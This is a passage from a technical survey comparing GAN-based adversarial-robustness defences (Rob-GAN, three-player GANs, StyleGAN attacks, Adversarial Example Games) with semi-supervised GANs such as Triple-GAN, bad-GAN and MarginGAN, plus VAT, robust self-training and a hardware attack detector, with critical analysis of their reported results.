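The best-known result, a rise from 29.6% to 36.4% with a ResNet-18 under a "strong" attack, comes from the paper's list of contributions and has no row in this table. Both numbers correspond to a change of about 0.07 if we interpolate between the last two rows, so they are at least consistent with the rest. Liu and Hsieh scale pixels from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so 0.07 is about 9/255 on the usual scale, slightly more than the common limit for CIFAR-10.

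On small images from 143 ImageNet classes, Rob-GAN raised clean accuracy from 20.05% to 32.4%, and accuracy under the strongest attack from 8.32% to 13.7%. Liu and Hsieh expected other gradient-based attacks to give the same results as PGD but did not report results for them.

The classifier also helps the generator. If a discriminator's output changes steeply with the pixels, the generator can fool it with slight weight changes that don't make the images much better. Liu and Hsieh derive a lower bound on the weight change needed to move the output from "fake" to "real", and this bound shrinks as the discriminator gets steeper. The bound does not prove that training will be slow, but in their experiments perturbing the real images made GAN training three to seven times faster.

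### Rewarding difficult images

Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019), in *A Three-Player GAN*, want images of traffic signs that are both realistic and hard to classify. They keep the discriminator and the classifier as separate networks and start from a conditional GAN, one that makes images for a given class. Each round then has three updates:

1. The discriminator learns to separate real from generated images.
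2. The generator learns to fool the discriminator and to raise the classifier's loss on its images.
3. The classifier learns from a mixture of real images, images from the current generator and images from the generator's initial version.

The second update uses a gradient reversal layer between the generator and the classifier. The layer passes images forward unchanged, but in the backward pass it flips the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by a weight λ. The reversed gradient makes the images harder for the classifier instead of easier.

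As printed, the formula for λ gives values between −0.9 and −0.8, which would reward easy images. Vandenhende and colleagues presumably meant

$$\lambda=0.1\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1\right),$$

where p is the completed share of training. This weight grows from 0 to 0.1, which fits their explanation that realism should take priority and that difficulty should count for more as the classifier improves.

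In a toy experiment with two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, the generator learned to place its points where the clouds overlap. This was counted as a success because a classifier has trouble there. But in the middle of the overlap, a point made for one class could just as well belong to the other, and no classifier can get more than half of such points right. The classifier's loss can't be used to tell a difficult image from an ambiguous one.

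The main experiment used 14 kinds of sign in clear weather, snow, rain and darkness. Training on real images alone gave a test accuracy of 83.38%. Adding images from an ordinary conditional GAN barely changed it (83.23%), while the three-player game raised it to 85.41%. When the classifier trained without real images, the game raised accuracy from 77.08% to 79.83%. Since ordinary generated images did not help, the gain probably came from rewarding the generator for difficult images. But the gain is only about two points, and no margins of error are given. Vandenhende and colleagues didn't attack the classifier or ask people to check the labels, so their claim that it became "more robust" refers to accuracy on ordinary test images.

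### A generator that stays fixed

Poursaeed and colleagues update the classifier but never the weights of their StyleGAN. With s for its style variables, n for the noise variables behind the fine detail, g for the generator and J for the classifier's loss, each step of the untargeted attack is

$$s\leftarrow s-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_s J\big(F(g(s,n)),k\big),\qquad n\leftarrow n-\delta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_n J\big(F(g(s,n)),k\big).$$

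The target k is the class the classifier considers least likely. The attack again uses the fast gradient sign method, but applies it to the generator's variables instead of the pixels. For more variety, Poursaeed and colleagues attack small groups of neighbouring layers separately. In pictures of bedrooms, the top layers control the viewpoint, the middle layers control the furniture, and the bottom layers control colours and materials.

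The method discards any example that needs more than ten steps, to keep unrealistic images out of the training data. Style changes took about 7 to 9 steps on average, so this limit probably removes many style-based examples. It may remove more as the classifier improves, which would leave the most resistant images out of training.

The method raised clean accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5% on ten kinds of scene from LSUN, a large photograph collection, and from 95.7% to 96.2% on classifying celebrity faces by gender. A cat-or-car classifier trained on LSUN also improved on ImageNet pictures, from 91.4% to 92.0%. These gains are small, and it is unclear whether they came from the attack or the extra data, because the comparison lacks a classifier trained on ordinary StyleGAN images.

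The larger claim is that the classifier is robust to attacks not used in training. The table compares the method with ordinary PGD training and with perceptual adversarial training, which uses a learned measure of visual difference to limit changes to the image.

| Attack on LSUN scenes | Poursaeed and colleagues | PGD training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.5% | 81.2% | 72.4% |
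| StyleGAN variables | 78.4% | 6.3% | 18.3% |
| PGD | 39.4% | 56.7% | 40.1% |
| moving pixels | 47.8% | 5.1% | 46.3% |
| recolouring | 52.3% | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| perceptual | 28.9% | 2.8% | 30.1% |

Poursaeed and colleagues report an average accuracy on unseen attacks of 42.1% for their method, 13.0% for PGD training and 36.5% for perceptual training. The averages cover different attacks because only their method trains against the StyleGAN attack. The averages for the other two include that attack as unseen, which lowers them.

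A fairer comparison tests each pair of methods on attacks that neither used in training. On those attacks, the new method leads PGD training by a wide margin, 43.0% to 15.3%. It leads perceptual training by 46.5% to 43.0%, but nearly all of that lead comes from recolouring, which was not entirely new to the classifier because StyleGAN's bottom layers also change colours. A stronger reason to prefer the method to perceptual training is its clean accuracy, which is 17 points higher. On PGD attacks, however, PGD training remains well ahead, at 56.7% to 39.4%.

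The user study gives better evidence than the MNIST experiments that adversarial images keep their intended labels. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial LSUN images, and the majority chose the intended class for 99.7% of those with altered noise and 98.7% of those with altered style. Altering an image is less likely to turn a kitchen into a church than a 7 into a 1. But the study didn't include faces, and Poursaeed and colleagues assert without checking that coarse style changes leave a face's gender unchanged.

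Workers also judged whether images were real. They judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images to be real, compared with 74.3% of those with altered noise and 70.8% of those with altered style, so the attack makes the images only slightly less realistic. The workers also saw 2,400 real photographs, but without knowing how many of these they judged to be real, it is hard to tell how close the generated images come to passing for photographs.

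### What an equilibrium would require

When generator and classifier train together, each update changes the other's task, so it is not obvious that training has an end point. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, prove that one exists under certain conditions. Their generator g receives an image x, its label y and a random code z, and returns an altered image within a fixed distance of x. The classifier f trains to label it correctly:

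$$\max_{g}\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),y\big)\big].$$

By the theorem, the order of max and min makes no difference, so the game has a Nash equilibrium. At this equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

A small example shows why this needs conditions. Suppose there are two classifiers, A and B, and two attacks, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. The loss is 1 if the classifier is fooled and 0 otherwise. If the defender chooses first, the attacker picks the attack that fools the chosen classifier, and the loss is 1. If the attacker chooses first, the defender picks the classifier that the attack doesn't fool, and the loss is 0. The order stops mattering only when both sides can randomize equally between their two options, which gives an expected loss of 0.5 either way.

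The attacker mixes strategies through the random code z. For the classifier, Bose and colleagues assume a convex set of classifiers, meaning that the average of any two also belongs to the set. They also assume a convex loss, so the averaged classifier's loss is no higher than the average of the two losses, and a generator that can represent practically any function within the distance limit. The set of all classifiers is convex, and so is the set of linear classifiers on fixed features. The set of networks of one fixed design is not convex, because the average of two such networks is usually a function that no single network of that size can compute. Bose and colleagues treat networks as approximately convex, but they leave open whether gradient training reaches the equilibrium.

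The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, with only the distance limit to guard against wrong ones, and it includes nothing that judges whether examples look realistic. Bose and colleagues built the game to attack classifiers they could not query. Their generator fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks of a known design 87% of the time, but it raised the error of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network only from 12.9% to 21.6%. They left training robust classifiers to future work.

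### How joint training fails

In the example with two classifiers, training without mixing would cycle. The first attack beats A, the classifier becomes B, the generator switches to the second attack, and the classifier returns to A. Gradient training can also cycle in very simple games. In one such game, one player changes θ to raise the product θφ, while the other changes φ to lower it. The equilibrium is at θ = φ = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the squared distance from (θ, φ) to the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step. With η = 0.02, the distance is about 150 times as large after 25,000 steps.

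In *Three-Player Game Training Dynamics*, Christofferson and Yanez (2022) extended this model to three players. They point out that the discriminator and classifier of Vandenhende and colleagues never affect each other directly, so the generator in effect plays two separate games. In simulations of this arrangement, the players reached equilibrium only when they took turns and used negative momentum, which subtracts part of the previous step from the next. When all three players affected one another directly, most runs settled at a point that suited two of them but not the third. Updating the maximising player first, then the other two together, worked with more momentum settings.

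Each player in these simulations was a single number, and Christofferson and Yanez offer no proofs. Vandenhende and colleagues alternated updates to the generator and classifier but trained the classifier with positive momentum. The classifier still improved, so a useful classifier evidently doesn't require an exact equilibrium.

If training is cycling, the loss on generated images should keep swinging without getting smaller. A clearer sign is that accuracy on images saved from earlier generators drops again each time the current generator starts producing different images. Mixing old images into each batch counters this forgetting, as Vandenhende and colleagues do with images from their initial generator. It does not stop a generator from finding new mistakes, as Dunn and colleagues showed over thirty rounds of retraining.

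A generator can also collapse to a few examples. Liu and Hsieh note that auxiliary-classifier GANs easily start to ignore the random code and make one fixed image per label. The classifier soon learns these images, so its loss on them should fall almost to zero while a fresh attack still succeeds. If the generator then switches to another image, the loss jumps. Because a low loss can be mistaken for robustness, it helps to generate many images with the same label and measure how much they differ. Liu and Hsieh split the classification loss and got less distorted, more distinguishable images. Keeping the generator fixed prevents collapse while the classifier trains, but it doesn't add variety that the generator already lacked.

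Drifting labels are harder to detect. An image that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes has an average loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, however good the classifier is, so the loss on generated images stops falling. If 20% of the generated images have wrong labels, a classifier that always agrees with people scores 80% on them, and one that scores higher has learned some of the errors. Clean accuracy may also fall. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on examples from Song and colleagues' search, its clean accuracy dropped from 99.5% to 98.2%. They suspect that poor image quality caused the drop, but people had also disagreed with the intended label for more than a tenth of such digits.

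Loss curves cannot show whether the generator preserves labels, because the loss can also stay high when the labels are correct but the attack is strong, or when the classifier is too small for the task. People need to label samples throughout training, since a generator that preserved labels against the first version of a classifier may not do so against a later one. Putting a low weight on difficulty or limiting the number of attack steps reduces this risk but makes the examples weaker.

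### Detecting attacks on a processor

*EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, MICRO 2022) applies the same approach outside images. It trains a detector for attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit a processor's shortcuts to leak secret data. The detector is a single-layer network that takes as input 145 counts of events inside the processor, such as cancelled memory loads. The processor switches on protections only when the detector raises an alarm, because leaving them on would slow it down all the time. In simulations, this cut the slowdown caused by one protection from 74% to 3.46%.

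EVAX's generator turns random numbers and the name of an attack type into a list of such counts. A discriminator learns to accept real samples with the right name and to reject both generated samples and real samples with the wrong name. After training the GAN, Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues generate about 257,000 attack samples and 70,000 harmless ones, then retrain the detector on the enlarged dataset. The generator therefore learns from the discriminator and never from the detector's mistakes, which makes EVAX closer to Rob-GAN's use of extra images than to adversarial training against the current classifier.

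One network's loss rises when the other's falls, so neither training curve shows when to stop. The researchers therefore compute how strongly each pair of counts rises together during an attack, and compare the pattern in generated samples with the pattern in real attacks of the same type. They start collecting samples when the difference becomes small. This comparison serves as an automatic label check, but it cannot establish that any program would produce the generated counts.

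On 1.2 million samples from three tools that create evasive attacks, the new detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.985, compared with 0.797 for an earlier detector (guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1). The earlier detector read only 106 counts, so the new detector's additional counts may explain part of the improvement. When Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues left one type of attack out of training at a time, the new detector still caught several of the omitted types, including 99% of the samples of one memory attack. Three others, MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre, leaked data before the detector reacted. It recognised at least 99% of their samples only after training on real examples of them.

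## How three-player models relate to semi-supervised GANs

Training a classifier alongside a generator, as Vandenhende and colleagues do, requires a label for every real image. Labelling photographs costs much more than collecting them, and semi-supervised GANs need labels for only a few. Many of these models have the same three networks as the defences, but they are usually built to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and researchers seldom attack the finished classifier.

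### A classifier with one extra class

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, turned an ordinary classifier into a discriminator by adding one class. Besides the K real classes, the network can answer "generated". Odena (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed the same design at the same time. If D(x) is the total probability that the network gives to the K real classes, each kind of image has its own loss:

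- A labelled image costs −log p(y | x, real), the usual classification loss.
- An unlabelled image costs −log D(x), because it must belong to one of the real classes even if nobody knows which.
- A generated image costs −log(1 − D(x)).

The losses for unlabelled and generated images together make up the discriminator's side of the original GAN objective.

The network doesn't actually need an extra output. A classifier computes a score for each class, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the score for "generated" can always be 0, and its exponential 1. With l₁ to l_K as the scores for the real classes, this gives

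$$D(x)=1-\frac{1}{Z(x)+1}=\frac{Z(x)}{Z(x)+1},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{l_k(x)}.$$

Suppose that there are three classes, with scores of 2, 0 and −1. Then Z = 7.39 + 1 + 0.37 = 8.76, and D = 8.76/9.76 ≈ 0.90. Among the real classes, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. If all three scores fall by 3, those percentages stay the same, but Z shrinks to 0.44 and D drops to about 0.30. An ordinary classifier makes no use of the overall level of its scores, and the semi-supervised GAN uses it to tell real images from generated ones. (Energy-based classifiers exploit the same spare quantity.)

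By the same formula, the loss on an unlabelled image pushes up the score of class k at a rate of p_k(1 − D), where p_k is the probability of class k among the real classes. In the example with D = 0.90, the rates are about 0.09 for the leading class and 0.01 or less for the others. At D = 0.30, the rate for the leading class is 0.59. An unlabelled image therefore mainly strengthens the leading class, and the effect is greatest when the classifier classifies the image as fake. Generated images push the scores down, again mainly that of the leading class.

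Salimans and colleagues tried two ways of training the generator. Feature matching trains it to reproduce the average activations that real images produce in a middle layer of the classifier. Minibatch discrimination still trains it to fool the discriminator, but the discriminator can compare the images in a batch, so it can detect a generator that keeps making the same one. With minibatch discrimination, people told generated MNIST digits from real ones in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, barely better than guessing. Feature matching produced digits that were easy to recognise as fake, but a much better classifier. Trained on 100 labelled digits and the rest of MNIST unlabelled, the classifier misclassified 93 of the 10,000 test images.

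Odena compared the semi-supervised GAN with the same network trained without updating the generator. The GAN raised accuracy from 75.0% to 80.2% with 25 labelled digits and from 89.5% to 92.8% with 100, but made almost no difference with 1,000 (96.5% against 96.4%). With 100 labels, Odena's error is over 7%, while Salimans and colleagues report less than 1%. One reason may be that Odena's published algorithm uses only labelled and generated images. The networks also differ, so unlabelled images may not explain the whole gap.

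### Two jobs for one network

In *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) attribute the link between better images and a worse classifier to using one network as both discriminator and classifier. Suppose that the generator is perfect and makes an ordinary image of a 7. The network should give the image a 50% chance of being fake, but it should also be confident that the image is a 7. Li and colleagues argue that one network cannot converge on both answers.

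This argument is too strong for the extra-class design. If the scores are 0 for "7" and −10 for every other digit, Z is almost exactly 1 and D is about 0.5, yet the network still gives "7" nearly all the probability if the image is real. The conflict is sharper in CatGAN, an earlier design without an extra class, whose classifier should make confident predictions for real images and spread its predictions across the classes for generated ones. The journal version, *Triple Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019), repeats the argument with CatGAN as its main example.

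A weaker version of the claim is plausible for both designs. A real network has a limited number of weights, and the details that show an image was generated, such as faint repeated textures, are seldom those that distinguish a 1 from a 7. Training the network for both tasks can therefore produce features that suit neither.

Li and colleagues also point out a separate problem. The discriminator in these designs receives an image without a label, so its output cannot train the generator to produce a requested class, such as the digit 7.

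### Three networks and their image-label pairs

Triple-GAN, the model that Li and colleagues proposed, uses separate networks for classifying and discriminating. Its discriminator judges pairs of an image and a label, which come from three places:

- The labelled data provide real images with their true labels.
- The classifier takes an unlabelled real image and supplies a label.
- The generator takes a label and a random code, and supplies an image.

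The discriminator learns to accept pairs from the labelled data and reject all others. The classifier tries to get its pairs accepted by choosing better labels, and the generator by making better images. With p for the distribution of real pairs, p_c for the classifier's pairs and p_g for the generator's, the objective is

$$\min_{C,G}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log D(x,y)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_c}[\log(1-D(x,y))]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\log(1-D(x,y))].$$

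Li and colleagues set α to ½. The best possible discriminator then returns p/(p + p_α), where p is the real distribution and p_α = αp_c + (1 − α)p_g is the mixture of the classifier's and the generator's pairs. The game reaches equilibrium exactly when this mixture equals p. If either the classifier or the generator moves closer to p, the other must too, so their training objectives don't conflict.

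A mixture can be correct even if it contains two errors that cancel. Suppose the data consist of two equally common scribbles, a and b. People read a as a 1 in 80% of cases and as a 7 in the other 20%. For b, these percentages are reversed.

| Pair | Real data | Classifier | Generator | Average of classifier and generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, "1" | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| a, "7" | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
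| b, "1" | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| b, "7" | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

This classifier is far too confident, and the generator, given the label 1, produces the wrong scribble 40% of the time instead of 20%. Their average still matches the real data, so the discriminator provides no training signal to change either network.

Li and colleagues therefore add the standard cross-entropy loss on labelled images, E_p[−log p_c(y | x)]. Apart from a constant, this loss equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to p_c, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and it is lowest only when p_c = p. In the example, the loss is infinite because the classifier gives zero probability to labels that do occur. Once the classifier's pairs match the real ones, the mixture can match them only if the generator's pairs do too, so the equilibrium is unique.

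Another loss trains the classifier on generated images with their intended labels. It doesn't change the equilibrium, where the classifier and generator already agree. It could do harm early in training, so Li and colleagues switch it on only after 200 or 300 passes through the data, when the generator makes recognisable images.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation doesn't strictly follow their theoretical analysis. A discriminator that has only 100 labelled digits can memorise them and reject every other real digit. To prevent this, they also present some unlabelled images as genuine pairs, with labels from the classifier. The discriminator learns to accept some of the classifier's pairs and reject others, so its target is no longer the true distribution. The classifier also has extra losses on unlabelled images, which reward confident answers on MNIST and SVHN, and on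 CIFAR-10 reward giving the same answer when random noise disturbs the network.

### Results with few labels

Triple-GAN had lower error rates than the extra-class GAN with feature matching in every comparison that Li and colleagues report:

| Data set | Labelled images | Extra-class GAN | Triple-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 16.77% | 4.81% |
| MNIST | 50 | 2.21% | 1.56% |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.93% | 0.91% |
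| MNIST | 200 | 0.90% | 0.67% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.11% | 5.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.63% | 16.99% |

Triple-GAN's largest gain, with 20 labels (two per digit), was also its least stable. Its error rate averaged 4.81% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.95 points, so it must have been much higher than the average in some runs.

Part of the improvement does not come from the GAN. On CIFAR-10, the classifier alone, with its extra loss for consistent answers, had an error rate of 17.7%, which is 0.9 points lower than the extra-class GAN's. Adding the generator and discriminator lowered the error by only another 0.7 points. They helped more on SVHN, where the classifier alone had an error rate of over 10% and the full model had 5.77%. Without the loss on generated images, the full model's error rose to about 7.8%.

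Results in the journal version also suggest that the gain comes from the loss on generated images. This version uses a stronger classifier, a "mean teacher", which is trained to agree with a running average of its earlier weights. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and slightly shifted and flipped training images, this classifier's error was 13.18%, and Triple-GAN reduced it to 10.01%. Without the loss on generated images, Triple-GAN's error was 13.68%, no better than the mean teacher alone. Evidently the classifier benefits from the extra labelled images and hardly at all from the discriminator's feedback on its labels.

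The generator also needs the unlabelled images. When Li and colleagues trained a version of the model on only the 4,000 labelled images, the Fréchet distance between generated and real CIFAR-10 images rose from 17.9 to 42.3. In the comparison without shifted and flipped images, the model's advantage over the mean teacher shrank from 4.0 points to about one.

The advantage also shrinks as the classifier improves. With a deeper network and 4,000 labels, Triple-GAN reduced the error only from 6.61% to 6.54%, which is within the variation between runs. Li and colleagues conclude that this generator couldn't further improve such an accurate classifier, and they expect better GANs to help. They didn't attack any of these classifiers, so the results show only clean accuracy.

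### A generator that should miss the data

In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) start from the same puzzle as Li and colleagues but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They keep the extra-class design and prove that a perfect generator doesn't help the classifier in that design.

The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant to all of an image's scores doesn't change its class probabilities. It starts with any classifier that fits the labelled images as well as possible, even if it does badly on all others. Subtracting log Z from each image's scores makes Z equal to 1 and D equal to ½ for every image. In the earlier example, the scores 2, 0 and −1 become −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. No discriminator can do better than ½ against a perfect generator, so the bad classifier reaches the lowest possible total loss, as a good one would.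 The unlabelled images therefore don't help training choose between the two.

This result assumes a network of unlimited flexibility. Under that assumption, the loss doesn't rule out bad classifiers, though gradient training may still find a good one. The result doesn't apply to Triple-GAN, whose classifier trains on generated images with class labels. A perfect supply of labelled 7s would help a classifier, but a generator would have to learn what a 7 is from very few examples.

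Dai and colleagues argue for a "complement generator", whose images fill the gaps between the classes. Their argument takes place in the network's feature space, where each image is a list of activations and each class score is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the network mistakes an unlabelled 7 for a 1, giving "1" a score of +1, and gives a labelled 1 a score of +2. Because the score is a weighted sum, it changes linearly between the two images and stays between +1 and +2. But the path from a 1 to a 7 crosses the gap between the classes, where training on generated images has pushed every class score to zero or below. This contradiction rules out the mistake, provided that generated images cover the gap, each class has at least one labelled image, and the network classifies its training data correctly.

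Covering the whole gap is a strong condition. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) relaxes it, requiring only some generated point between a labelled image and another real image. An imperfect generator is likely to produce such points without special training.

To get closer to a complement generator, Dai and colleagues add two terms to feature matching, one that rewards variety and one that penalises images to which a separate model trained on the real data gives a high probability. With the best combination for each data set, the method made 79.5 mistakes on MNIST and had error rates of 4.25% on SVHN and 14.41% on CIFAR-10, all better than Triple-GAN's original results.

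Dai and colleagues' evidence that the generator should produce bad images is weaker than their title suggests. On SVHN, rewarding variety cut the error from 6.83% to 4.63%, but later adding the penalty on probable images reduced it only from 4.25% to 4.19%. They didn't use the penalty on CIFAR-10, and they saw a clear effect only on MNIST, where it reduced the average number of mistakes from 85.0 to 79.5, with a standard deviation of about ten between runs. Generating varied images may matter more than avoiding realistic ones.

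Such a generator is of little use for making natural-looking adversarial examples, because the images it should ideally produce belong to no class and should not pass for real. Separating the classes in feature space also doesn't guarantee robustness, because a faint change to an image's pixels can move it far in that space.

### Generators that oppose or assist the classifier

In *MarginGAN* (2019), the generator competes with both the discriminator and the classifier. An image's margin is the probability the classifier gives its class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. If its class gets 90% and the others get 6% and 4%, the margin is 84 percentage points. The classifier learns to increase the margin of real images and reduce that of generated ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator accepts as real and that have a large margin.

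In MarginGAN, "fooling the classifier" means almost the reverse of what it means for an adversarial example. MarginGAN's generator succeeds when the classifier is sure of its answer on a generated image, whereas the generator of Dunn and colleagues succeeds when the answer is wrong. MarginGAN also trains the classifier to be unsure about generated images, which presumably limits the damage from poor ones that would otherwise teach it confident but wrong labels.

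According to *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), MarginGAN classifies better than Triple-GAN when labels are scarce. This ranking needs some caution because one NeurIPS reviewer (2019) asked for comparisons with the best methods of the time and for data sets harder than MNIST.

*3N-GAN* (Haque and Haque, 2021) also rewards the generator when the classifier gives confident answers, but its classifier isn't trained to oppose the generator. When the classifier assigns a class to a generated image with at least 90% confidence, it trains on the image with that class as the label. The generator is trained to lower the same loss, so it helps the classifier, although the paper calls their relationship adversarial.

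The only unlabelled images their model uses are generated ones, because hospitals usually store X-rays with a diagnosis. With 200 chest X-rays for training, accuracy at detecting pneumonia rose from 85.04% for an ordinary classifier to 91.52%, and with 2,000 it rose from 91.67% to 96.03%. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the generator's new reward, since EC-GAN, an earlier model in which the classifier doesn't influence the generator, reached 90.3% and 95.35%. EC-GAN was marginally ahead with 1,000 X-rays. With 624 test images, the margin of error is about 2 points, so a one-point difference between the two models could easily be chance.

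### The families side by side

The table lists these models alongside two defences against adversarial examples: Lee and colleagues' perturbation generator and Matyasko and Chau's critic.

| Model | Source of the images | Effect on the classifier | Where the images should lie | Input to the discriminator | Use of unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-class GAN (Salimans and colleagues) | generator, from random codes | helps indirectly, as examples of fakes | near the real data, in no chosen class | image | examples of real images |
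| Complement generator (Dai and colleagues) | generator, from random codes | helps by marking the gaps | between classes | image | examples of real images |
| Triple-GAN (Li and colleagues) | generator, from labels and codes | helps with extra labelled images | inside the intended class | image and label | images for the classifier to label |
| *MarginGAN* | generator, from random codes | opposes it by seeking confident answers | inside a class | image | training images with guessed labels |
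| 3N-GAN (Haque and Haque) | generator, from random codes | helps by making clear cases | inside a class | image | none |
| Lee and colleagues | generator, altering real images | fools it into wrong answers | near the original image | no discriminator | none |
| Matyasko and Chau | fixed attack on real images | fools it into the target class | inside the target class, once training succeeds | image, with one output per class | none |

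Models with three networks can have different purposes. Vandenhende and colleagues reward a generator for images that are difficult for the classifier, whereas Rob-GAN's generator makes images that the classifier labels correctly. Triple-GAN's classifier trains on the generator's images and their intended labels, so a generator that started to fool the classifier would be failing at its task.

### Does the critic differ from Triple-GAN?

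Matyasko and Chau note that their defence resembles Triple-GAN, but claim two main differences: their generator, which is the attack, "also fools the classifier", and they use the attack's dependence on the classifier to make the classifier more robust.

Triple-GAN's generator trains only to fool the discriminator, and its loss doesn't reward wrong answers from the classifier. The attack of Matyasko and Chau stops only when the classifier gives the target label, and it doesn't use the critic's output. Only the classifier's weights are trained to fool the critic. The difference in whether the classifier is fooled is greatest at the start of training and disappears in the ideal result, when people would agree with the classifier's new answers.

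The claim about dependence holds without qualification. Changing the classifier's weights slightly leaves Triple-GAN's next generated image exactly as it was, because the generator has weights of its own. The same change alters the next image from the attack, which follows the classifier's gradient. In both models the classifier trains to satisfy a discriminator, but through different routes. Triple-GAN's classifier can change only the label that it attaches to a real image:

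$$\sum_{y}p_c(y\mid x)\,\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big).$$

This is the classifier's loss from the discriminator in the journal version of Triple-GAN. The classifier lowers this loss by moving probability towards labels that the discriminator scores as more likely to be real, which requires only ordinary gradients. In Matyasko and Chau's defence, the target label is given and the classifier can influence only the image, which requires gradients through every step of the attack. Their critic therefore evaluates the image changes needed to alter the classifier's answer, rather than whether the answer is right, as Triple-GAN's discriminator does.

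Matyasko and Chau train on a fully labelled MNIST, but their method could probably also use unlabelled images. An attack needs a starting image and a target class different from the image's class, and the classifier's prediction could replace the true label. The critic would still need labelled images as examples of each class.

### Unlabelled images without a GAN

Virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses unlabelled images more directly. For each image x, it looks for the small change r that most alters the classifier's probabilities, and trains the classifier to reduce

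$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid x+r)\big).$$

If the change turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 60% and 40%, for example, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. The formula compares two of the classifier's answers, so it doesn't need the true label. Because it measures only whether those answers agree, a classifier that mistakes a 7 for a 1 is trained to give the same wrong answer for nearby images.

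VAT does about as well as the GANs when labels are few. Its error rates are 5.77% on SVHN and 14.18% on CIFAR-10 in the figures Li and colleagues collected for their journal article. A version that also rewards confident answers reaches 4.28% and 13.15% without a generator or discriminator. Those results are close to those of Dai and colleagues on SVHN and better on CIFAR-10.

Unlike most of the GANs, VAT is also directly connected to robustness, because it trains the classifier against the worst small change to each input. In Matyasko and Chau's MNIST tests, it did better than fast-gradient training but worse than training with their critic. All the training images had labels, so those tests don't measure the effect of unlabelled images.

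Two groups measured this in 2019. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on both sets.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This raised robust accuracy more than 5 points above the best earlier results. On SVHN, adding extra labelled images with their labels removed improved robustness by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain from keeping the labels.

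In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added the rest of the training set without labels. This raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the improvement they would have gained with the labels. With further images from 80 Million Tiny Images, they exceeded the previous best result by 4 points.

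A robust classifier must keep its answer the same around very many images, and an image can help teach this even if its label is only a good guess. Both groups also proved, for simplified data, that unlabelled images can replace most of the labels that robust training otherwise needs. But the guesses must be mostly right, and the unlabelled images must resemble those in the task.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) combined the extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images with larger networks and better training settings. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the classifier's robust accuracy was 65.88% with the extra pictures and 57.20% without them. The collection's creators withdrew it that year because it contained offensive labels and pictures. Researchers have since used generated images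 instead, mostly from diffusion models.

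## Using one network as both classifier and critic

A NeurIPS reviewer of Matyasko and Chau's paper asked whether the critic needs its own network or whether one network could be both critic and classifier. The reviewer also interpreted their objective as training a generative model of the joint distribution of images and labels, p(x, y). In this interpretation, the classification loss fits the conditional probability of a label given an image, p(y | x), and the critic's term fits that of an image given a label, p(x | y), because it makes images that an attack has pushed into the class "7" resemble real 7s.

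The match is loose, since the finished classifier gives label probabilities but cannot estimate how probable an image is. The reviewer added that joint models tend to help when data are scarce but reduce accuracy when data are plentiful. The MNIST results fit this only in part, because training against the critic raised LeNet-5's error on clean images but lowered the fully connected network's.

### A density in the class scores

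A year later, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how a single classifier can represent the whole joint distribution. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) gives the class scores l₁ to l_K a second meaning:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{l_y(x)}}{C},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_{k}e^{l_k(x)}}{C}.$$

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the constant C and leaves the usual label probabilities. The energy of an image is E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(lₖ(x)), so probable images have low energy.

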